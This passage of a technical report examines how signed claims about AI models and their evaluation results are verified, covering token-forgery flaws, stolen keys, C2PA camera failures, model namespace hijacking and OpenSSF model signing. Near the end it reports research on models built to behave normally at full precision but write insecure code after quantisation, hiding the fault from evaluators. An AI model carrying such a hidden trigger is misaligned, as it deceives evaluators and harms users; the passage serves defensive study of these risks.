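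The other flaw, algorithm confusion, arises when a library handles RSA signatures and HMAC through the same function. An RSA signature is verified with the signer's public key pk, while HMAC uses one secret key k that both sides share. The sender computes a code HMAC(k, m) for the message m, and the receiver recomputes it and compares. Many libraries had a single function, verify(token, key), for both. A website expecting RSA would call it with pk. If the token's header named HMAC, the library computed HMAC(pk, m) and compared it with the token's signature. Since pk is public, anyone could compute that value and forge a token.

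McLean proposed adding an algorithm argument, verify(token, algorithm, key), so that the application fixes the algorithm in advance. An application that needs several algorithms should keep a separate key for each. The token can then identify a key, and the verifier looks up that key's algorithm in its own records. McLean also proposed removing the algorithm label from the standard.

The IETF, an internet standards body, kept the algorithm label but restricted its use. Its official guidance, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), requires libraries to let the application list the algorithms it accepts and to use no others. Each key must work with exactly one algorithm, and the library must check this whenever it uses the key. Signers can still move to a new algorithm when an old one weakens, which was the reason for having the label.

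A list of permitted algorithms is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Some developers blocked the exact spelling "none", but their software ignored capitalisation when it read the label, so variants such as "None" got past the block. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in a draft replacement also titled *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, therefore recommend lists of permitted values. The draft also prohibits accepting "none" by default, which the existing document only advises against.

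The draft also covers applications that mistake a successful decryption for a successful signature check, which can happen because some libraries accept both encrypted and signed tokens. Anyone can encrypt a message to a public key, so decryption alone does not identify the sender. Libraries must let applications tell the two cases apart.

The permitted list works when programmers use it. In *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*, Fujie and Suzuki (2026) sent an unsigned token and an algorithm-confusion token to a verifier with such a list, and it rejected both. They wrote that verifier themselves to follow the guidance, so the result is only weak evidence about other people's software. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested existing libraries by giving many of them the same input and looking for differences in how they handled it. It found algorithm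 confusion in two JWT libraries, eleven years after McLean's article.

In SAML, the XML login format, an unsigned document can also pass as a signed one, an error known as signature exclusion. Web-in-Security's *Verification of SAML Tokens* shows how a reasonable-looking program can allow this. The program checks every signature in the document and accepts the document unless one is invalid, so it also accepts a document with no signatures. The fix is to treat a missing signature as a failure. One of the 22 services in the study had this flaw, compared with three of the 14 products that Somorovsky and colleagues had examined earlier.

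### Letting the document supply its own key

The standard allows a JWT header to include the public key that checks the token. In 2018, the JavaScript library node-jose used such a key by default. An attacker could generate a new key pair, sign a token with the private key and put the public key in the header. The signature was mathematically correct, but it showed only that the token's author had signed it.

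Villa and colleagues attribute the flaw to mismatched assumptions. The library's developers left applications to decide which keys to trust, while application developers took a successful check to mean that the signer was trusted. Neither piece of code looks wrong by itself. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw by disabling embedded keys by default.

The same flaw appeared in Authlib, a Python library, in March 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27962* (2026), Authlib used the key in the token's header whenever the application passed no key of its own. Reporting an error would be safer, since a missing key is more likely to be a configuration mistake than a choice to accept tokens signed with any key.

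In SAML the equivalent attack is certificate faking. The attacker signs a login document with a new key, and the website checks the signature without checking that the key belongs to an identity provider it trusts. Sheffer and colleagues say that when a token names an issuer, the application must confirm that the key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it does not. A header may give a web address for the key instead of the key itself. The application should then fetch keys only from addresses on its own list, partly because an attacker could otherwise make the server send requests into its internal network.

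An envelope can still safely carry a certificate. Mdoc, a format for mobile driving licences, keeps the signer's certificate in a part of the envelope that the signature does not cover. This is acceptable because, as Fujie and Suzuki describe, the verifier follows the certificate's chain up to an authority it already trusts. An attacker can swap in another certificate, but the replacement will either lead to no trusted authority or contain a key that does not match the signature.

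Attackers can then target that list itself. Web-in-Security found that in six of the 22 SAML services, an attacker could add a certificate to the service's settings by luring someone with access to those settings to a malicious web page. Some of those six services resisted every other SAML attack in the study.

To verify a model's Sigstore signature with the OpenSSF tool, the user must specify the signer's expected identity and the service that vouches for it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. An attacker's own certificate will fail this check even if it is valid, because the identity will not match. Deciding which signers to accept for which claims is a separate matter of policy.

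### Accepting a signature on the wrong kind of document

A trusted signer may sign many kinds of document with one key. An application that checks only that the signature is valid and comes from that signer can therefore accept the wrong kind of document.

Cosign, a Sigstore tool, checks signed statements about software packages. Each statement has a type, such as a vulnerability scan or a list of components, and a user can use cosign to check for a particular type. MITRE's *False positive signature verification in cosign* (2022) records that this check could succeed when the package had no statement of the requested type, as long as it had a valid statement of another type. In the record's example, a real package had a vulnerability scan with a genuine signature but no signed component list, and cosign still reported success when checking for the component list.

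The maintainers fixed this in version 1.10.1, but a similar fault came to light in 2026 in a different cosign command, which checks statements about ordinary files. OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026) describes two causes. With older signature files, the command mishandled errors from the type check, and with newer ones it skipped the check, so it could print "Verified OK" for a statement that was of the wrong type or that it could not read. Users who had not upgraded could avoid the problem by making sure the command's check of the contents was on.

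A signed label offers no protection unless the recipient checks it. SAML documents name the website they are for, but 17 of the 22 services that Web-in-Security tested accepted a login document meant for a different website. Researchers had known about this attack since 2008. Far more services were vulnerable to it than to signature exclusion, perhaps because the document is genuine and only its destination is wrong.

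Under RFC 8725, a signer can distinguish kinds of document by giving each its own type label, requiring different fields in each, using different keys, or naming the intended recipient. Sheffer and colleagues require the resulting rules to be mutually exclusive, so that a document valid as one kind always fails as another. The type label has to be specific. Sheffer and colleagues note in the 2026 draft that "JWT", which the original standard recommended, is ineffective because it fits every kind of token.

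### DSSE and its encoding

DSSE, the envelope that in-toto and OpenSSF's model-signing format use, avoids much of this by having fewer labels. It has no algorithm field, so the signer and verifier agree on the algorithm beforehand, much as McLean wanted for JWTs. It may include a key ID, but *DSSE Protocol* (2024) treats this as an unauthenticated hint. A verifier may use it to choose which of its trusted keys to try first, but must not base any security decision on it.

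The document type, by contrast, is compulsory, and the signature covers it. DSSE combines the type t and the payload b into one string of bytes before signing, a step known as pre-authentication encoding (PAE):

PAE(t, b) = DSSEv1 · |t| · t · |b| · b

Each dot stands for one space, and |t| and |b| are the lengths of t and b in bytes, written as ordinary decimal numbers. Take the payload "hello world", which has 11 bytes, and an invented type "example/greeting", which has 16. The signer signs these 41 bytes:

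`DSSEv1 16 example/greeting 11 hello world`

Changing the type to "example/farewell" leaves the lengths the same but changes the bytes, so the signature no longer verifies. The opening "DSSEv1" identifies the encoding and its version, which helps distinguish these signatures from any others made with the same key.

The lengths are there because spaces alone would not show where the type ends. The type "a b" with the payload "c" and the type "a" with the payload "b c" would both give "a b c", and one signature would fit both. With the lengths, the encodings are different:

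`DSSEv1 3 a b 1 c`

`DSSEv1 1 a 3 b c`

The verifier rebuilds this string from the envelope and checks the signature over it. It then rejects any type it does not support before parsing the payload. The payload can contain anything, including spaces or text that looks like another envelope, because the verifier never has to search it for a boundary. If a policy requires several signatures, the verifier counts distinct trusted keys, so two signatures from the same key count as one.

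*DSSE Protocol* advises against general types such as "application/json". That type identifies only the encoding, and two applications that use JSON could interpret the same fields differently. In-toto has its own type, but it covers every in-toto statement. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, the documentation of one commercial product, shows the usual layout, in which the outer label identifies an in-toto statement and the payload contains the signer's assertion. A second label in the payload, the predicate type, distinguishes a vulnerability scan from a component list. The cosign faults concerned this inner label, so a verifier has to check both labels.

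### COSE and protected headers

COSE, the compact binary format, keeps more labels and divides them into protected headers, which the signature covers, and unprotected headers, which it does not. Authlete's *Class SigStructure* reproduces the structure that a COSE signer signs, which contains a context string, the protected headers, any outside data that both parties have agreed to include, and the payload. The context string differs between messages designed for one signer and those designed for several, so a signature made for one form does not verify in the other.

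Fujie and Suzuki altered a protected header in an mdoc credential, and the signature check failed, as it should. The check protects a genuine message from relabelling. As with JWTs, it does not stop an attacker from writing a new message with any label, so the verifier still has to check that the algorithm is on its own permitted list.

| Label | JWT | COSE | DSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | In the signed header | In the protected header | No field; agreed beforehand |
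| Key or certificate | Optional, in the signed header | Optional, in either group of headers | Optional key ID, outside the signature |
| Document type | Optional | Optional | Required and signed |

Designers who use COSE have to decide whether each label goes in the protected or unprotected headers. Mdoc leaves the certificate unprotected, whereas Google's media provenance code protects both the algorithm and the certificate chain. Protecting the certificate prevents someone from replacing it with another certificate for the same key. DSSE requires fewer such decisions, which is a reason to prefer it for a plain evaluation result. COSE suits the proposed receipts for single model runs, where small messages matter more.

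### Draft, trial and final results

Suppose the evaluator in the 2.4% example uses one key to sign four kinds of record: a list of the model's files, a draft result for colleagues to review before the grading is complete, a trial record with made-up figures to test the signing software, and the final result of 12 harmful replies to 500 prompts. All four could have valid signatures and name the same model digest d, but only the final result should count towards a rule that accepts rates of up to 3%.

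If the evaluator uses in-toto statements in DSSE envelopes, the outer type is the same for all four, so the predicate type has to separate them. "Evaluation result" is too broad, since it fits the draft, the trial and the final record. Separate types are safer than a single type with a field for "draft" or "final", because software written before that field existed would probably ignore it and read the draft figure as final, but would reject a record whose type it did not recognise. The type should also include a version number, so that older software does not misread a field whose meaning has changed.

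Trial records need stronger protection because their figures are invented. The evaluator should sign them with a separate key that no verifier accepts for real results. If a program then fails to check the type, as cosign did twice, it will still reject the trial record because the signer is not on its trusted list. Managing a second key is little extra work for an organisation that already manages one. A separate key for drafts would add the same protection, and is worth having if drafts leave the evaluator's own systems.

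The verifier should look for a final evaluation result by its exact type and fail if there is none, even if the model has other valid signed records. Types are much easier to require from the start. Sheffer and colleagues warn that making them compulsory in an established format causes updated software to reject documents from older software that lacks the label. Established formats can only adopt a weaker rule, under which a type may be absent but must be correct if present. Few evaluators sign their results yet, so a new format for evaluation results can make the type compulsory without this problem.

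## Who signed the claim

Checking the signature and the document type shows that someone with a particular private key signed this kind of statement. To decide whether to trust the signer, the verifier also has to establish whose key it is, whether that party alone controlled it at the time, and whether the party was entitled to make this claim.

The answers can differ. In the 2.4% example, a certificate may correctly link the key to the evaluator while a thief holds a copy of the key. Even an evaluator in full control of its key is the wrong party to state which data the developer used for training, because it did not see the training. Some of the worst failures occur when software establishes who owns a key and then accepts the claim without checking who controls the key or whether the owner is the right party to make the claim.

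### How a key gets a name

To get a certificate, an applicant generates a key pair and sends the public key to the certificate authority in a request. The applicant signs the request with the private key to show that they hold both keys. The authority then checks the name. For a website, it may ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site. For a company, it may consult an official business register. If the check succeeds, the authority signs the certificate, which also lists the permitted uses of the key.

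When the verifier follows the chain of certificates upwards, it also checks that every certificate above the signer's allows its holder to issue others. The top certificate must be on the verifier's trust list, which names the authorities it accepts.

A name is therefore only as reliable as the least careful authority on the list. Web browsers trust more than a hundred top-level certificates, and most of the authorities that hold them can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains, and browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists. A list for a single purpose can be much shorter. C2PA maintains a list of authorities that issue certificates to cameras and software that have passed its conformance programme. No such list appears to exist for AI evaluators.

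Sigstore replaces the authority's check of a name with a login. The signing tool generates a new key pair, and the signer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The provider returns a signed token that confirms the login. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account and expires after ten minutes. The tool signs the model, records the signature in the transparency log and discards the private key. Verifiers can still check the signature years later, because the log or a time-stamping service recorded a time that shows the signing took place within those ten minutes.

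The verifier has to check that both the login provider and the account are the expected ones. Otherwise, a stranger could sign as the evaluator by using a provider that lets its users claim any email address. The account can also belong to an automated process in a particular code repository, which lets a verifier accept signatures from the evaluator's official release process and reject those from an employee's personal login.

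The private key exists only briefly, so a thief has little chance to steal it, and the evaluator has to protect the account instead. Someone who takes over the account can obtain valid certificates until the evaluator regains control. Each use leaves an entry in the log, but this helps only if the evaluator watches the log for signatures it did not make.

### Names that look right

In late 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first camera to add a C2PA signature to every picture. A technology writer then tested Adobe's Verify website, where anyone can upload a picture to see who signed it. The writer made a self-signed certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG", which no authority had checked, and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy, along with details copied from a real M11-P photograph. The website reported Leica Camera AG as the signer and displayed Leica's red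 logo.

The signature was mathematically correct. The website had apparently checked for Leica's name in the certificate without comparing the key with Leica's or requiring a trusted issuer. Anyone can put any name in a self-signed certificate, so the name doesn't show who signed the file. The website was at fault, not the C2PA format, because the file contained the public key needed to detect the forgery.

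Requiring a trusted issuer rules out invented names, but confusing ones can remain. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. The well-known payments company Stripe was registered in Delaware. The certificate authority issued Carroll's certificate correctly, because his company had that name.

Internet domains are safer identifiers than company names because each domain has only one holder at a time. A lookalike spelling can still fool the person who first enters the evaluator's domain into the verifier's settings, though not software that compares domains exactly. That person should get the domain directly from the evaluator rather than from a claim that needs checking.

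### Storm-0558: a stolen key accepted too widely

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, by presenting login tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and could use it to pose as any user.

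The key belonged to Microsoft, so checking its owner would not have helped, but Microsoft no longer had sole control of it. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. No automatic alert warned staff that an active key was getting old.

The key should still have worked only for consumer email. Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business accounts, but customers had asked for a single place to look up the active keys of both systems. Microsoft provided one without adequately updating its software libraries to tell the two sets apart, so business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The theft was a failure to control the key, and this was a second failure, to check what the signer was entitled to do. The Cyber Safety Review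 Board concluded that without this second failure the intrusion would have been far narrower and would not have affected any business or government customer.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in logs that came only with a premium licence. Microsoft withdrew the key later that month and investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023, it publicly named a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source. It then realised it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been taken, so it could not be sure it had closed the security gap.

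Several of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations limit the damage from an undetected key theft. Providers should replace keys automatically and often, for example every month, and restrict what each key can sign, in some cases to a single customer. They should log every access to a private key and keep those logs for at least two years after the key expires. A provider can also record every token it issues and reject any token missing from the record, as Google does where possible.

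A transparency log can serve as that record for public claims. If verifiers accept only evaluation results that appear in the log, a thief has to publish each forgery where the evaluator can see it. An evaluator who checks the log regularly could then discover a forgery in days instead of years, although the log does not prevent the forgery.

### Nikon: a genuine signer and a false impression

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with an authenticity service that added signed C2PA records to photographs. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a serious flaw, reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with a picture already on the memory card without checking where the stored picture came from. Horshack used a picture from a second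 camera, which did not have signing enabled, and combined it with a completely black frame. The first camera signed the result, and an online C2PA verification tool accepted it.

Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The camera had a valid certificate and had produced the file, so no one needed to steal a key or fake a name. But people who saw the signature would assume that the camera had photographed the scene, which the signature could not establish.

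PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse to combine unsigned pictures, while Horshack proposed that it not sign multiple exposures at all. Either change would prevent the camera from signing a composite that contains an unsigned picture. The camera could also sign a weaker claim, listing the stored picture as an ingredient in the C2PA manifest and leaving readers to judge it.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, including those issued to honest photographers. The email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, warned that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance."

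Revocation did not immediately stop the false signatures from working. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera deleted its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's online service, so a camera that stayed offline could keep signing. The available checking tools could look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default, so they continued to accept the images. When Horshack forced the lookup, the images failed verification. Horshack then asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source C2PA program, to make the lookup the default.

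The service was still unavailable a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released another firmware update in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) does not include a fix for the signing feature.

### Signatures that only the issuer can check

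Ansari says that Anthropic and Google sign the intermediate reasoning that customers send back to them. Outsiders cannot check these signatures, whereas the public could examine Nikon's.

A provider can reserve signature checking for itself in two ways. It can use HMAC, whose shared key must stay secret because anyone with the key can forge signatures as well as check them. Or it can use an ordinary digital signature and keep the public key private. It could later let anyone check those signatures by publishing the public key, whereas a provider using HMAC would have to switch to a different method.

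Private checking is adequate for returned reasoning, because only the provider needs to know whether the customer has changed it. But it would be a poor basis for a safety claim, because if a regulator and a developer disagreed about whether the developer had signed it, the regulator would have to ask the developer and trust the answer. An evaluator should therefore use a signature that anyone can check.

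### A proposed register for model providers

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes signatures on model replies that customers could check themselves. It is another individual Internet-Draft, dated 7 August 2026, and borrows from the systems mail servers use to detect forged senders.

Under the proposal, a company that runs a model attaches a seal to each reply. The seal is a signature over the exact bytes of the reply, the names of the model and the provider, the time, and a digest of the customer's request. A separate organisation, the registrar, publishes a signed list called the serving register. For each provider, the register lists the public keys for checking its seals, the models it may serve and the web addresses it may serve them from. A seal is invalid if it names a model that is not in the provider's entry. The entry also records whether the provider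 has promised to seal every reply. If it has, the customer's software treats a missing seal as a failure.

The customer's software must look up the register entry for the provider that the customer meant to contact, and reject the reply if the seal names a different entry. If the software instead looked up whichever entry the seal named, a seal from any other registered company would pass. Flores observes that a signed object that specifies its own authority "proves only self-consistency", which also describes the false Leica certificate.

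The registrar's key would be an attractive target, since a thief could use it to write false entries. To guard against this, each provider can publish a digest of its public keys under its own internet domain. A forger would then need both the registrar's key and control of the provider's domain. Providers that publish no digest don't get this protection, and a dishonest registrar could still mark an honest provider as revoked.

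A provider could also seal a false statement, for instance by running a cheap model and naming an expensive one in the signed statement. The seal would pass every check. Flores accepts this but argues that the customer would at least hold a signed falsehood that the provider could not disown. This would help in a dispute only if someone found other evidence of the substitution. The benefit is hypothetical for now because, although software for checking the seals exists, nobody operates a production register, and Flores knows of no provider that signs its replies.

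### Which repairs would have worked

Most repairs deal with only one of the three questions, so each would have helped in some of these cases and not in others.

| Repair | False Leica certificate | Stolen Microsoft key | Nikon's multiple exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of signers for each claim type | Prevents it | Limits it to consumer accounts | No effect |
| Separate keys for separate roles | No effect | Limits it only if verifiers enforce the separation | No effect |
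| Key held in secure hardware | No effect | Makes theft harder | No effect |
| Joint signatures | No effect without a list of signers | Thief needs another key | Helps only if the other signer checks the source |
| Checks on what enters the signing service | No effect | No effect once the key is stolen | Prevents it |

A fixed list of signers works best when each entry covers one type of claim. In the example, the verifier would accept final evaluation results from two named evaluators, and lists of model files from the developer. It would identify each signer by an exact key, or by an exact account and login provider, and ignore display names. Such a list takes little work to maintain while few organisations evaluate models, but it puts new evaluators at a disadvantage, and its owner has to protect it from tampering.

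If the developer and the evaluator have separate keys, a thief who steals one cannot make claims in the other's name, and the developer cannot sign its own "independent" result. However, Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business accounts, and the separation failed because its software accepted either. Separate keys therefore need an accompanying list of signers. The evaluator also has to keep its key out of the developer's reach, even when it runs its tests on the developer's machines.

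A hardware security module signs data without releasing its private key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends such isolated key storage, but accepts that traditional modules may not suit some very large services. An evaluator signs far fewer documents than a login service, so scale is not an obstacle. The remaining weakness is that the module will sign whatever an authorised user submits. Horshack exploited a similar weakness by getting the camera to sign with its key, without having to extract the key.

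If a claim needs joint signatures, a thief must steal more than one key to forge it. Suppose each key has a probability p of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If a claim needs signatures from both of two keys, the probability that a thief can forge it is p². If it needs signatures from any two of three keys, the probability is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, these probabilities are 0.01% and about 0.03%. The two-of-three rule is slightly weaker, but it lets the evaluator keep working after losing a key. Most of the benefit disappears if all the keys are on one server, or if one person approves whatever another has signed.

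If every result needed signatures from both the developer and the evaluator, the developer could block an unfavourable result by refusing to sign. Requiring signatures from two people at the evaluator, or from two independent evaluators, would avoid this. The developer could still sign a separate claim confirming which model it supplied.

The evaluator's signing service can address the Nikon problem by checking what it receives. Before signing the 2.4% result, it could confirm that the file came from the evaluator's own test system, recount the 12 harmful replies from the individual grades, and compare the model's digest with the one in the test log. But these checks only trace a result back to its recorded source. The service can still receive accurate records of a badly designed test, just as a camera that rejects every unsigned file can still photograph a screen.

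## Which model the claim describes

Once the verifier accepts the signer, it has to check that the claim describes the model it is about to use. The evaluator in the 2.4% example tested one set of files with one set of settings, and the result may not hold for any other, so the claim has to identify the model precisely enough for a stranger to recognise it months later.

### Names, versions and digests

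A claim can identify a model by name, version or digest. A name is easy to read, but whoever controls it decides which files it refers to and can change them at any time. A version number is more specific, provided the publisher never uses the same number for different files. A digest doesn't require trusting the publisher in this way, because anyone can compute it from the files.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) illustrates the difference with Git, the version-control system behind most software projects and the Hugging Face model hub. A Git branch is a name that moves to newer versions by design. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but its owner can move or delete it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always refers to the same content.

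Software developers learned not to rely on names alone. In 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad broke thousands of builds. Many projects now keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every component, and check each download against a digest.

People can't read digests, and even correcting a spelling mistake in one file changes the digest of the whole model. A claim should therefore contain a name for people and a digest for software, and the verifier should use the digest to identify the model.

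### Model names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its name. When an author deletes its account, anyone can register the author name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that a stranger can do this to replace a model that other people's software still requests by name.

If the author deleted the account without transferring the model, requests for the model fail until somebody registers the name again, so users notice an outage. If the author first transferred the model to another organisation, for example after a takeover, users get no such warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location. If a stranger later registers the old author name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without any interruption.

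Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model and deployed it through the platform's catalogue. Code in the model then gave them access to the environment running it. Vertex AI's catalogue had marked the model as verified for deployment, but the mark was attached to the name, so it stayed when the files changed.

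Google has scanned daily for orphaned models since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of any it finds. This protects Vertex AI customers, but thousands of open-source projects also contain names that a stranger could take over. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, security experts recommend requesting a specific commit instead of a name and keeping copies of models in a trusted location.

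Evaluation results have the same problem. If the claim in the 2.4% example named the model but left out its digest, the figure would appear to describe any model that replaced it under the same name.

### The Maverick leaderboard entry

A model's name can also mislead without any attack. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But the score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an experimental chat version, not to the model people could download.

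LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that readers could judge the replies themselves, and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

The votes were real and the score was accurate for the model that received it, so a signature from LMArena would not have prevented the confusion. A digest of the tested model could have, because anyone with the released files could have seen that they did not match. However, a leaderboard that reaches a model through its developer's servers has no files to hash. The developer would have had to sign a statement of the tested model's digest, which would at least have made a mismatch easy to prove. A digest would not show how many other variants the developer had tried before choosing one to publish.

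### OpenSSF Model Signing step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers weights, configuration files and tokenizers as a single unit. (A tokenizer divides text into the pieces that a model processes.) Signing and checking take four steps:

1. List the files. The signer's software goes through the model's folder and records the path of each file, apart from any it has been set to ignore.
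2. Hash each file. The software computes a digest for each one, with SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another hash function.
3. Sign the manifest. The software puts the paths and digests into an in-toto statement, wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope and signs it. It saves the result in a separate file, usually called model.sig, with the certificate or other information needed to check the signature.
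4. Recompute on receipt. The verifier's software checks the signature, hashes the files it has received, and compares the new manifest with the signed one. Any difference makes the check fail.

Suppose the developer in the 2.4% example publishes a folder with four files. The manifest would contain the following entries, with the digests written as h₁ to h₄:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
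| `weights.safetensors` | The numbers that training produced | h₁ |
| `config.json` | The model's structure | h₂ |
| `tokenizer.json` | Rules for dividing text into pieces | h₃ |
| `chat_template.jinja` | Markers placed around each message | h₄ |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeds after the model is signed, then fails after config.json is deleted, even though the weights are unchanged.

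The manifest also guards against mixing files from different releases. If each file were signed separately, a user could mistakenly combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat points out that signing files one by one does not ensure that they work together as intended. With OMS, the mixed folder fails verification because it matches neither release's manifest.

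Hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size. For large models, the signer can divide each file into shards, which are one gigabyte by default, and hash them in parallel. The manifest then has an entry for each shard. The verifier must use the same settings, because a list of shard digests can't be compared directly with a list of file digests. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, the software can detect the signer's settings automatically.

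Maruseac and colleagues list three occasions for checking the signature: when a model hub receives the model, when someone selects it for an application, and when a developer uses it to build another model.

### Files that the manifest leaves out

By default, the tool ignores Git files, such as the folder with the project's history, and the signer can exclude others. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* says this option is for files that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the signer will not distribute. Its example excludes README.md, which on Hugging Face is the model card. If a signer excludes the card, somebody can later change the test results in it and the model will still pass the check. A signer who wants people to rely on the card should therefore keep it in the manifest.

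Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, cause an error unless the signer allows them. This is a sensible default because a link can lead outside the folder.

Since version 1.1.0 of the tool, the signature has recorded which files the signer ignored, and the verifier's software can skip the same files automatically, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Users therefore don't need to find out the signer's settings, but the signer can decide which files go unchecked. A careful verifier would read the list of ignored files and reject the model if any of them affect how it runs.

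The same version added an option to ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. Without this option, an extra file makes the check fail. The option is useful if the folder contains logs or temporary files, but risky if the program that loads the model chooses files by name or type. It would be safer to copy only the listed files into an empty folder and load the model from there. IBM takes the strict approach with its signed Granite models and tells users to make sure no files have been added, removed or modified before they run the check.

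The signature protects configuration files and chat templates if they are in the signed folder. A chat template places markers around each message so the model can tell the user's words from its own, and changing it can change the model's behaviour. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation, is usually not in the manifest because the operator adds it when the model runs. The folder may also contain default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, but the operator can override them. A successful check therefore confirms which files the operator started with, but not how the operator runs them.

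No security advisory appears to exist for the tool itself, but its release notes record a serious bug. In version 1.0, the command-line program could report that verification had passed after a signature check failed. It also returned a success exit code, so an automated system could have loaded an altered model. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1, and version 1.1.0 corrected several errors in the handling of ignored files. Anyone who depends on the tool should occasionally test it with a deliberately altered model, as in Red Hat's demonstration.

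### Attaching a test result to a signed model

The OMS signature covers a list of files, but an evaluator needs a single value to put in the subject field of a test result. The tools can compute one, called the root digest, from the digests of all the files, and it can serve as d in the 2.4% example. securesign's *Model Transparency* project maintains a separate version of the tool with a command that prints a model's digest, following the same rules for ignoring files as the signing command.

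If the evaluator includes the model card and the developer excludes it, they will compute different digests for the same model. The evaluator should therefore record the hash function, the list of ignored files and whether the software divided files into shards. Copying the developer's settings is simplest.

In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, project contributor ralphbean proposes storing test results and other signed claims beside the model, each as a separate in-toto statement with the root digest as its subject. In the proposal's example, a company's quality team tests a downloaded model and adds a signed result. The production system then loads the model only if it has the required signatures from the security and quality teams.

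The proposal conflicts with the rule that a new file makes the check fail. If the developer's signature covers everything in the folder, the evaluator can't add a result without breaking that signature. In a related discussion, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the model signature should not cover other signed claims, because each has its own signature and people need to be able to add new ones throughout the model's life.

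The disadvantage is that somebody can then delete a claim unnoticed. ralphbean answers that users can set a policy requiring certain claims from certain signers, so that a missing claim counts as a failure. This works only for results that the user knows to expect. A distributor could still remove an unfavourable result that the user has never heard of and leave everything else intact.

The developers have not yet settled the question. A change submitted in December 2025, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, 2025), would have made the tool ignore attestation files by default, but by April 2026 it was on hold while the project worked out a general approach to exclusions. The model signature itself could also hold more information, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) mentions a plan to store model card information there. That would suit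 facts the developer knows at release, but an independent evaluator's result should stay separate because it comes from a different signer, usually at a later date.

### Quantised and fine-tuned versions

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Either change gives the model a new digest, so a strict verifier will not apply the 2.4% result to the new version. Users of these versions will reasonably ask whether the strictness is necessary.

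The evidence on ordinary quantisation is mixed. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested compressed language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models compressed to 4 bits per weight performed about as well as the originals, but those compressed to 3 bits performed significantly worse. The 2.4% figure is therefore some evidence about a 4-bit copy, although it was not measured on that copy.

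A hostile developer can make the difference much larger. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after compression to GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. An evaluator who tested only the full-precision version would have found nothing wrong. When the aim was to make a model write insecure code, the two versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points.

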